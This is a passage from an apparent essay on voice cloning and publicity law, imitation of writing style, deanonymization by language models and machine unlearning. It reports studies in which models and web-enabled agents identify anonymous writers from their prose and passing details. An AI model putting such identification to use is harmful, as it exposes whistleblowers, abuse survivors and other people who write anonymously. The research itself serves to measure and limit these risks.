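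On 24 November 2026 the plaintiffs filed a new complaint that added 16 acts, including The Chicks. The next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new complaint. The Tokyo Ticker reads the denial as procedural, since the motion had attacked the earlier complaint. Suno can file another motion. The new complaint also covers Suno's v6 model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. If v6 can imitate Isbell without having trained on his records, a rule about training data would not protect him from it.

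### Tools made for imitation

Penhale would have to sue each advertiser who used his voice, and by then the file might have spread across the internet. Some legislators have therefore targeted the tools used to make replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice, including a simulation that listeners can readily identify as theirs. The act also makes a company liable if it makes available software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

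The proposed NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right throughout the United States. That version would cover highly realistic computer-generated imitations of an identifiable person, and would prohibit distributing products primarily designed to produce replicas of a specifically identified person without permission. It has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody.

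A website with a button marked "Joel Penhale" would break both rules. A tool that clones the voice in any clip a user uploads is harder to classify. Its main function is to produce individuals' voices, but Tennessee's courts would have to decide whether that function includes producing them without permission. The federal bill's wording seems to exclude the tool, because nobody designed it to copy a specifically identified person. A general speech model that learned from Penhale's audiobooks among many others would fall outside both rules.

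There are good reasons not to restrict general voice-cloning tools. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* mentions developers who recreate the voices of people who have lost their speech through illness or accident, sometimes free of charge. Actors could also use a clone of their own voice to perform in languages they don't speak. The article describes one application that makes a clone after the user reads 50 set passages aloud. Some applications require particular sentences to make it harder to clone someone who isn't taking part. This serves as a check on consent before anyone makes an embedding, but it protects Penhale only from people who use those applications.

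In 2025, Denmark's government proposed an amendment to the copyright act that would let anyone, famous or not, object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Hilda Marrack could object if someone posted a fake video of her, even though she could hardly show that her voice has commercial appeal. But like the law on advertisements, the amendment would apply only once somebody published the imitation.

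### The stored template

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has regulated the representation itself since 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face or hand geometry, among other things. Before a company collects such data, it must tell people in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get their written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and may not sell it. People can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

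In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass without giving his mother written notice or asking her to sign a release. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not need to, because a violation of the boy's rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act was enough to sue. The legislature had reasoned that people can change a stolen account number but not a thumbprint, so a remedy after the misuse is too late. This is the same argument as the one based on how easily weights can be copied. It gives people a claim over the template to protect them from misuse. In 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that repeated scans of the same person count as one violation, which reduces the damages but does not change the right.

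The Act does not define "voiceprint", but a speaker embedding seems a strong candidate. The encoder that produces it was trained to tell speakers apart, and comparing Penhale's embedding with a new clip would show fairly reliably whether he is the speaker. A company might reply that it uses the embedding only to generate speech. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the face signatures Facebook computed for people without accounts, because Facebook could not identify anyone from them. To rely on that decision, the company would have to show that it could not identify Penhale, which is difficult if the file has his name on it.

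Marrack's claim is strongest under this Act. Suppose she lives in Illinois and the charity put a photograph of her finishing the run on its website. The Act does not cover the photograph itself, but courts have allowed claims over face templates computed from photographs. Clearview AI computed such templates from billions of pictures on the web so that police could search for faces. In 2025 a federal court approved a settlement that gives the people affected a stake in the company. It did not matter that the pictures were public. A face-search company that made a template of Marrack without asking her would owe her damages even if nobody ever searched for her.

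The Act gives her much less protection against a general image generator that trained on the same photograph. Its weights contain no scan of her face, and the company could not produce one if she asked. The law therefore protects her best against *dedicated* representations. People whose voices went into general models have tried other arguments. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta for using their voices to develop AI. In August 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

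Consent can also make such rights less protective than they seem. In September 2026, a California judge dismissed a proposed class action over voiceprints because the plaintiff had agreed, when he opened his account, to let Meta use his personal data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. If a line in the terms of service is enough, companies will add one, and few people will know they have given up any rights.

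### A clone that nobody uses

Suppose a start-up computes Penhale's embedding from an audiobook and stores it but never uses it. He can probably sue in Illinois, and he might also have a claim in China. According to Linklaters' *Court actions speak louder than words*, China's Civil Code forbids making, using or publishing a person's image without consent, and protects voices in the same way. A Chinese court relied on this in the country's first judgment on an AI-generated voice, but the clone in that case was already in a product. It is still unclear whether making one is enough.

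It is unclear whether Japanese law would let Penhale object to the making of a voice clone. Nishimura & Asahi (2026), a law firm, explains that Japanese portrait rights protect people from being photographed without consent as well as from publication. In January it thought these rights were unlikely to cover voices. Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* reports that in August an expert panel at the Justice Ministry said the law should protect voices in the same way as portraits. If that includes the protection against being photographed, Penhale could object to the making of a clone. But Nishimura & Asahi points out that training AI on existing portraits generally involves no photography, and computing an embedding from an existing audiobook involves no new recording either. The Tokyo ruling would not help him, because it is about exploiting a voice's commercial appeal,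 and keeping the file in a folder does not do that.

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. She considers whether the person depicted would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. In her view, the distinctive wrong is using someone's digitised face or voice to show them in a way they would not be willing to be shown. She bases this on a right to control how others represent us digitally. Her account explains well why Penhale could complain if an advertiser made him praise a product he despises. But the start-up has not made him say anything, so by her reasoning it is hard to find a wrong in the unused file.

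Carl Öhman asked in 2020 why most people consider a private sexual fantasy about someone permissible but condemn a man who makes a sexual deepfake of her and never shows it to anyone, when she is equally unaware of both. He argues that we cannot judge such videos one at a time, because they belong to a practice that degrades women. In 2025 the UK made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even for private use. Both his argument and the offence concern finished images that somebody made to look at, so they do not extend easily to 256 numbers that represent a voice but have never been used to generate speech.

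John Danaher and Sven Nyholm come closer to giving Penhale a claim. In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024) they look for conditions that most people could accept for making and using a partial copy of a real person. The person should give informed consent to both the creation and the continued use of the duplicate. The duplicate should do at least some good, its makers should limit the risks, and people who deal with it should know what it is. It should also not be used in situations that call for the real person. The start-up fails the first condition, and would fail it even if Penhale had happily recorded the audiobook, because agreeing to narrate a book is not agreeing to a clone. Lehrman and Sage say the same about their recordings.

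Consent to creating the embedding may matter even if nobody ever uses it. Most people would feel wronged if they found out that a neighbour had copied their house key, even if the neighbour had never tried the door, because the copy is useful only for getting into their house. The embedding is likewise useful only for imitating Penhale's voice. But the key gives the neighbour a power that strangers lack, while the embedding gives the start-up no such power, since anyone with a clip of Penhale can compute it again.

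The better argument compares what each side stands to lose. Penhale's interest in the unused file is weak, but nobody benefits from keeping it, and the start-up could have asked him first with a single email. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have both agreed to let the company ElevenLabs clone their voices, so asking is a normal way to do business. Even a weak interest may be enough to put the start-up under a duty that is so easy to meet. The same argument fails for a general speech model that learned from Penhale and many thousands of others, because the model is useful for purposes that have nothing to do with him, and its developer would have to ask all of them.

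If he has such a claim, it should include the power to change his mind, since Danaher and Nyholm want consent to continued use as well. An actor with a disease that will take away his speech might have a voice clone made now and not use it for years. He consented to the clone, and having it does him some good even before he uses it. But if he came to dislike the idea of a machine speaking for him, the company would have no good reason to keep the file.

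### Soundalikes and chance

A company's satnav voice could sound like Penhale even if the company never used his recordings. The company might have told an actor to imitate him, as Ford's agency told Hedwig to imitate Bette Midler. It might have hired an actor who naturally sounds like him, as Google says it did for its NotebookLM voice. Or it might have picked a random embedding that happened to be close to his.

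The strongest objection to a right based on resemblance alone is that it could keep actors who naturally sound like someone famous from earning a living with their voices. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice after the actor Scarlett Johansson called it "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another professional actress, who had used her natural speaking voice. If that is right, the other actress lost the part because of the complaint. A rule that gave famous people rights over every voice like theirs would let whoever became famous first control other people's natural voices.

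Random voices raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose that one random voice in 10,000 is close enough to Penhale's for his listeners to mistake it for him, and that the same is true of each of 5,000 working voice actors. The chance that a new voice resembles at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If a company generated ten voices, at least one would almost certainly resemble an actor's. These rates are invented, and real voices cluster, but a rule against resemblance alone would forbid most artificial voices.

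A company can't use this excuse forever. If people buy the satnav because they think the voice is Penhale's, the company is profiting from his reputation, however it got the voice. Once he tells the company, it can no longer say it didn't know. *Midler* requires deliberate imitation, and keeping a voice because customers think it is his seems close to that. The Tokyo Ticker suggests that the Japanese court and government guidance point to a similar test of whether people recognise the person and whether someone is profiting from it.

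Penhale can have a complaint about an imitation even if the company has no learned representation of him, and a general model can contain a good deal of his voice without anyone using it to imitate him. Laws against imitation are therefore poor evidence that people have claims over representations. They protect Penhale's reputation and livelihood, and would do so even if speech models had never been invented.

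### Parody and impersonation

Some imitations should not require consent. A satirist who clones a minister's voice to read out the minister's broken promises needs listeners to recognise it, and the minister would refuse permission. Impressionists have always imitated people without asking. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft both leave room for such imitations, and in *Midler* the court acknowledged that free speech protects many uses of a person's identity in the media, especially informative or cultural ones. De Ruiter's questions about deception and intent also lead to sensible answers here, because they distinguish a sketch that nobody could mistake for the real minister from a fake phone call that tells people not to vote.

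These exceptions work because a court can listen to the sketch. They are much harder to write into a law about making or keeping a clone, since the satirist's file and the fraudster's may contain the same 256 numbers. The Illinois Act has no exception for parody, so a satirist who computed a voiceprint there without a written release could be liable. A law could let people make a clone without consent for purposes such as satire and require them to delete it afterwards, but the satirist would then have to justify the sketch before writing it. For a minister, who has other ways to answer back, it seems better to judge the finished sketch than to restrict the clone. Penhale has a stronger case for being asked first, because the people most likely to clone him want a cheap narrator.

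## Writing style

A publisher that wants cheap fiction has much the same reason to imitate Frances Tulloch's writing as an advertiser has to clone Joel Penhale's voice. Publicity laws may stop the publisher from selling the imitation under her name, but they seldom explicitly cover prose style. Tulloch owns the copyright in her ten novels, but a new scene in her style need not copy any lines from them.

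### What counts as a style

A person's writing style is the set of patterns that distinguish their writing, whatever the subject. Suppose a novelist, Tulloch, joins long sentences with "and", rarely describes faces, and ends scenes a line earlier than other novelists would. Some of these habits will also appear in her letters to the council. Her style is different from any text she has written, since a new page can have it without repeating a phrase from an old one. It is also different from her subjects, since other novelists can also set their books in fishing villages.

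The line between style and content is hard to draw. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) reduces a literary passage to plain statements, such as "Forrest admitted that he had bullied the Princess for many years". Style is roughly whatever the statements leave out. But a novelist's habit of noticing bullies is arguably part of her style too, and the statements would preserve it.

Measurements suggest that writing style distinguishes people much less reliably than fingerprints do, although Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) call it a linguistic fingerprint in *Catch Me If You Can?*. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, turned each of a set of Amazon reviews by 2,144 people into an embedding, using a program that places texts by the same author close together, much as a speaker encoder does with recordings. Two reviews by the same person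 were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. If you pick one pair of each kind at random, the pair by the same person will be closer about 96% of the time.

### How a model picks up a style

A general model learns some people's writing styles during its ordinary training, and a user can then ask it to imitate one of them by name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on Reddit users. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. Of 166 accounts that the model said it knew and could recognise from real comments, it named 74 from at least one imitation. Of 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognised, it named none. No human reader judged the imitations, so the model may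 have been recognising its own idea of these people, but it had such an idea about dozens of pseudonymous strangers.

A user can also paste samples of a writer's work into the prompt without changing the model's weights. Anyone with a Tulloch paperback could do this, even with a model that had never trained on her writing.

Fine-tuning on one author's writing changes a model's weights. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the excerpt from the description and the author's name. Since the description supplies the events, the model mostly learns how the author would tell them.

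### Trained writers against models

To test how good these imitations were, Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each task, a writer got 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the scene, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The fine-tuned models also wrote an excerpt in the style of each of the 30 living authors.

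The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written of the two or, with the author's original passage in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. The study reports odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds ratio is

(p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))².

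For the trained writers' judgements of style, the ratio rose from 0.16 with prompting to 8.16 with fine-tuning, so p rose from about 29% to 74%. The table converts the other ratios the same way.

| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Closer in style: prompted | Closer in style: fine-tuned | Better written: prompted | Better written: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
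| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned excerpts shared little wording with the originals, so copying does not explain the improvement. The number of words an author had published also made little difference, so Tulloch would be no safer with three novels than with ten. The median cost per author was $81, including 100,000 words of raw output. A manuscript of that length would cost $25,000 at the rates the study paid its writers.

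The results for individual authors are less reliable than the averages, because each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, which the study compared with three human ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, also concede that trained writers may not be especially good mimics and that short excerpts cannot support conclusions about whole novels. However, the models date from 2024, so the prompting results probably understate what current models can do.

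### Imitating ordinary people

Models have been less successful at imitating ordinary people. Wang and colleagues gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 people who wrote news articles, emails, blogs or Reddit posts, together with a summary of what to write. A program trained to judge whether two texts share an author accepted more than 94% of the imitated news articles and emails, but only 50 to 66% of the Reddit posts and about 20% of the blog posts. The news result is weak evidence that models can imitate personal style, since the program also accepted more than 93% of the articles that models wrote without seeing any samples. This is probably because journalists write alike or on regular subjects.

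Gupta and Ishihara used a stricter test. They picked the 100 reviewers whose writing was most consistent, showed six models three reviews by each, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the samples fell below the threshold that best separates same-author pairs from other pairs. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded at most 3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Under each type of prompt it reused about 700 sentences word for word, whereas the reviewers' own reviews had 58 sentences in common. One reviewer wrote that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini repeated the sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit".

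Three reviews may be too little to go on. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a system ten years of messages by one of the researchers and had the researcher's friends chat with it. When the friends had to choose between the system and another friend imitating the researcher, they took the system for the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds. When they had to choose between the system and the researcher, they correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing.

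Hilda Marrack has published nothing, so a general model has no writing of hers from which to learn her style. A fraudster who wanted to write to her clients in her style would first need her emails.

### Recognising an anonymous writer

Suppose Tulloch posts anonymously on a forum for people whose parents have dementia, and another member pastes the post into a chatbot and asks who wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested this kind of request on a large scale. They gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. One set consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Only Hal Daumé, a member of the research team who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

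Fable recognised people far more often when it had read more of their writing. It named the writer of 31% of recent Reddit comments, but the figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum in the past year and 2% for people who had not posted there at all. It recognised every story by authors with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by authors without a profile there. Its confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy, as answers to which it gave a confidence of at least 25% were correct 87% of the time. Letting the model reason for longer raised its success on accounts it had read little from from 8% to 38%, so the group of people it can recognise depends partly on how long it reasons.

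Not all of these successes depend on style. The researchers had another model reword the texts to disguise who wrote them. On Reddit, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%, so most of its accuracy presumably came from what people said. On a smaller set of private reviews, it fell from about 41% to 15%, which suggests that wording mattered more there. Models also seem much better at this than people. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that human researchers correctly identified who wrote anonymised papers 11% of the time, against 42% for language models under the same conditions.

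A different method could identify people who have published almost nothing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web access and summaries of what people had written on the technology forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agents identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These people were probably easier to find than most, because they had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links. But the agents work from details that people reveal in passing. If Marrack wrote anonymously about being a bookkeeper who had run in memory of her aunt, an agent might well find the charity's results page, even though no model had learned anything about her.

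Tulloch's interest in staying unrecognised is separate from the interests in avoiding exposure, misdescription and imitation. Her novels are public and she is glad for people to read them. The harm is that a model familiar with them can attach her name to something else she wrote on the understanding that nobody would know it was hers. Desai and colleagues mention whistleblowers and survivors of abuse, for whom recognition could be dangerous.

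A devoted reader might recognise Tulloch too, but there are few such readers, and they would have to come across the post. A model can check every post on the forum. When the researchers queried Fable directly, it gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments, but through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, it gave no answer for 323. The writer's claim therefore looks like one over how a model is used, and a developer could meet it fairly easily by having its models decline requests to identify writers, without changing what the models have learned. That would not work for published weights as capable as Fable's, though the open model in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named only 5% of the conference reviewers.

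### Why copyright leaves style free

Copyright protects the words an author chose and, to some extent, the details of her plots and characters. It does not protect facts, ideas or general ways of writing. If the first novelist to tell a story in clipped present-tense fragments had owned that style, later novelists would have needed permission to use it for decades, and courts would have had to decide where one style ends and another begins. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that if a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romances, they compete with her but do not infringe her copyright.

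The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel thinks the boundary is less firm than this suggests. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, he argues that a style is a combination of expressive choices, which copyright might protect as a whole even if it protects none of them alone. That argument could help Tulloch challenge a story that combined many of her habits, but no court in the cases discussed here has adopted it.

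The Munich court that found song lyrics in ChatGPT's weights took the usual view of style. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court treated analysing word choice, range of expression and repetition as ordinary data mining, whose results developers may turn into parameters. The ruling therefore gives Tulloch her best claim over a memorised chapter, but no claim over a model that has only learned to write like her.

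### The market argument

In the United States, developers defend training on books as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed in separate rulings about how this fourth factor applies to imitation.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and, as ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* reports, called it "spectacularly" transformative. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* describes Claude as "mimicking human reading and writing", and Alsup relied on that comparison. He wrote that someone who read the modern classics, memorised them and then "emulate[d] a blend of their best writing" would not violate the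 Copyright Act. In response to the complaint that Claude would flood the market, he said that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also lead to an explosion of competing works. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) notes that he left the authors' claims over pirated copies to go to trial. Anthropic later settled those claims for $1.5 billion.

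Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because children cannot "generate literally millions of secondary works" in a fraction of the time the originals took. He accepted a theory of market dilution, under which AI books can harm an author's market by competing with her books even if they copy none of her sentences. He still ruled for Meta, because the 13 authors who sued had offered no real evidence of such harm. He also doubted that the harm would affect all authors equally. He suggested that readers would go on buying Agatha Christie, but that cheap AI novels might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

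Chakrabarty and colleagues think their experiment undermines this reassurance about famous authors, since readers preferred the fine-tuned imitations of such authors. They conclude that tuning a model on one author's books to imitate her should not count as fair use, and that general models have a stronger defence. But their readers did not know who had written each excerpt, and some people buy the new Tulloch because it is by Tulloch. The experiment shows that an imitation could satisfy her readers, but not whether they would accept one knowingly. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure might weaken the preference, though they think a low enough price could still win readers over.

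Dilution is also an odd basis for a claim over a learned representation. A first-time novelist whose book came out last week suffers from the flood of AI-generated writing as much as anyone, perhaps more, even if no model has learned from her work. Tulloch shares her complaint about what AI does to their trade, but that complaint has little to do with what a model has learned about Tulloch.

### Trading on a writer's name

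A product can also profit from a writer's name. In 2026 a dispute arose over an expert feature in the writing assistant Grammarly that used real writers' names. Suppose a similar product offered to improve your short story with "advice from Frances Tulloch". She could object that she had not agreed to this and that users would credit her with advice she never gave. Her objection would be just as strong if the model had never been trained on her novels and its advice was generic, and perhaps stronger, since the bad advice would appear under her name.

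Other uses of a name are harmless. Critics have called Sally Rooney "Salinger for the Snapchat generation", and J. D. Salinger's estate has no good reason to stop them. A user who types Tulloch's name into a prompt to write a birthday poem isn't selling anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy author who asked an AI to emulate another writer, by name, and accidentally left the prompt in the published novel. Readers saw the name only by mistake, so the other writer's complaint must be about the imitation rather than the name.

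### Whether an imitation wrongs her

Suppose a company buys Tulloch's ten novels, tunes a model on them and sells the resulting stories under an invented name. The stories copy none of her sentences. She might say that she spent thirty years developing this style and the company acquired it in an afternoon. But she has been paid for the novels, and writers have never thought they owed a fee for what they learned from one another. V. S. Naipaul began by trying to write like P. G. Wodehouse. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that human imitators need time and apprenticeship, which turn what they borrow into a voice of their own. That is a good reason to value human influence, but a weaker reason to think the company owes Tulloch something, because a gifted mimic who picked up her style in an afternoon would owe her no more than a slow one.

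She might say instead that her style is part of who she is. One of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed, after learning that they had preferred AI imitations, went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" The identification experiments lend her claim some support, since a style can evidently identify one person among thousands. But a right in one's style strong enough to stop the company would also stop parodists, and students who write a chapter in Tulloch's manner as an exercise. This argument is much stronger against people who pass off their work as hers, or who use her style to identify her when she writes anonymously.

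Her complaint about competition is more specific than the general one about dilution, since the company is after her readers and needed her books to reach them. By the study's figures, raw text for a thousand novels in her manner would cost about $3,100, an eighth of the price of one manuscript by a trained writer, though editing would add a good deal. Human imitators have always been allowed to take readers from the writers they admire, so substitution alone can't be the wrong. But substitution on this scale, aimed at one living person, has no real precedent. The freedom to imitate developed when imitators were few and slow, and it may be reasonable to limit it now that imitation is fast and plentiful.

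Her simplest argument is about deception, and it does not depend on AI. If the company sold the stories as lost works by Tulloch, it would wrong her exactly as a human forger would. If it sold them under an invented name, it would deceive readers, who may expect, as another of the interviewed writers put it, "another mind at work on the other side of this book". An honest label would fix that, but one such as "AI fiction in the style of Frances Tulloch" would bring back her own complaint, because the company would be using her name to sell the stories.

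Of these arguments, only the one from competition might give Tulloch a claim over the tuned model itself. Like Penhale's embedding, the model is useful mainly for imitating one person, and the company could have asked her. Her case is weaker than his, because a scholar could also use a model of her prose to study her sentences, and nobody who reads its output under another name will think that Tulloch is speaking. Any legal claim comes from the copying of her novels during the tuning, and it belongs to whoever owns the copyright. If she had assigned the copyright to her publisher, the publisher could license the model without her consent.

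## Whether a person can be removed from a model

A company can delete a model tuned on Frances Tulloch's novels, but removing her from a general model is much harder. EU law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, so it matters whether a developer can comply with an erasure request, and whether it still owes the person anything if it can't.

### What counts as removal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the term *machine unlearning* for one standard: the changed model should be indistinguishable from a model that the developer had trained without the material. Write D for the whole training collection and F for the part to forget. Training starts from random weights, so the same data give a slightly different model each time, and the standard has to compare probabilities:

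Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

Any behaviour that is likely from the model on the left should be about as likely from the model on the right.

A model can meet this standard and still answer questions about the person. A model trained without Hilda Marrack's four pages would still guess from her name that she is a woman, and might invent an occupation if pressed. A model that refuses to discuss her fails the standard, because a model that had never encountered her would have no reason to refuse. Yoon and colleagues complain that much research on "unlearning" checks only whether the model stops giving the right answer, and a refusal passes that check.

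Someone also has to specify what F contains. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could mean the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. Marrack's list looks short, but her aunt's obituary is mostly about her aunt, and the council minutes record what other residents said. If the developer drops whole pages, it also removes information about those people. There may also be copies elsewhere, and in *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) compare finding every training passage behind one piece of knowledge to looking for a needle in a haystack. Staufer notes that removal is easier for a search engine, because the person can submit a web address and the engine drops that entry from its index.

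### Retraining in whole or in part

The sure way to remove a person from a model is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch without their data. According to Nolte and colleagues, the energy alone can cost several million dollars.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described SISA training, which reduces the retraining needed to remove data from a model. The developer splits the data into separate parts, or shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Each model is trained on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy after each slice. When someone asks for a page to be removed, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before the model was trained on that page and retrains from there without it. The models trained on other shards never saw the page, so they don't need retraining.

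With 20 shards, removing one page takes at most a twentieth of the compute of a full retraining. If Marrack's four pages had landed in shards at random, the developer would expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 3.7 of them. But requests from twenty-five people with four pages each would affect 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 19.9 shards, so handling them together would save almost no compute. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, a serious handicap for language models, whose ability depends heavily on the amount of training data. Nolte and colleagues also point out that a developer can't add such a scheme to an existing model.

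### What retraining leaves behind

A model retrained without Tulloch's novels can still learn her plots and some of her best lines from reviews. Retraining without Marrack's pages would not stop a chatbot from finding them through a web search and drawing the Huntington's inference from them. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing a model alone can't show that information has been removed from a system that also has search, stored notes and later updates.

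Joel Penhale would gain even less from retraining. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model on a large collection of recordings, then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers. They gave each version a clip of one of the ten, asked for new speech in the same voice, and measured how closely the result matched the speaker.

| Model | Similarity to the ten speakers | Similarity to other speakers |
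|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Changed by guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

Retraining barely helped, because the model can clone a voice that was not in its training data. The method in the last row instead trains the model further to produce a random voice whenever it receives a clip of one of the ten. The random voices come from an unchanged copy of the model, which reads sentences with no clip to imitate. The resulting similarity is about the same as between two different people's voices.

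The same method worked on a speaker whose recordings had never been in the training data, lowering the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186, so it can't be removing what the model learned from those recordings. It trains the model to respond to one person's voice by not imitating it, and in that sense adds a learned representation of someone who was not in the model before. Penhale may well be glad of the result, but he would be asking for something quite different from erasure.

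The method may also depend on the model. When Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied it to another speech model, similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. They propose changing the activations instead, while the model runs. Their program compares the activations X for a protected speaker with the average for 30 other speakers, takes the direction S in which they differ, and subtracts most of what lies along it:

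X′ = X − α(X · S)S

With α at 1.2, similarity fell to 0.477 without any training, and the voices of people who had not opted out were unaffected. That similarity is still far above the level for two strangers. The company also has to keep a list of voice embeddings for everyone who has asked it not to imitate them.

Removal also gets harder as the number of speakers grows. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried to block 1, 15 and 100 speakers in a third model. They succeeded with up to 15, although speech meant to avoid one blocked voice could resemble another. Speakers from the training data were also harder to block than new ones, which suggests that training on Penhale's audiobooks leaves some trace of him in the model, even if the model can clone his voice without that training.

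### Changing the weights

Most work on text models tries to undo training without starting again. Ordinary training lowers a model's error on each passage. *Gradient ascent* raises the error on F, which on its own tends to wreck everything else, so the usual methods add a second term. The program adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

L = −(average error on F) + λ × (average error on R)

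R is a sample of material to keep, and λ sets its weight. Some versions replace the second term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on R. Others train the model to answer questions about F with "I don't know".

A developer could also edit one fact at a time, though the old answer may still come up when a question is reworded, as it did in Nolte and colleagues' "Macron" experiment. An edit replaces the old answer with a new one, so to remove Marrack's phone number a developer would have to choose another number, which might belong to somebody.

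Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built what became the standard test of unlearning, and they had someone like Marrack in mind: a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all of them and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20. Since the authors don't exist, the researchers knew exactly where the models had learned about them, and could train a reference model that had never seen the removed ones. For each question they computed

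truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) ÷ (probability of the right answer, reworded),

with a correction for length. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that it knows the answer. A statistical test then compares the spread of ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the reference model. The test gives a p-value, and below 0.05 the two models are clearly different.

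None of the four methods the researchers tried passed this test for even two authors. When they removed more, some versions passed but had become useless. One answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running".

As the models lost the chosen authors, they also lost much of their information about the other invented authors, less about real authors, and very little about the world in general. Gradient ascent alone can do far more damage. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, a 2025 paper on methods that avoid such damage, reports that removing a single invented author this way cut accuracy on the remaining authors from 0.70 to 0.39, and on general knowledge from 0.83 to 0.22. If a developer removed Tulloch this way, the model would also lose other novelists, who might have wanted to stay in it.

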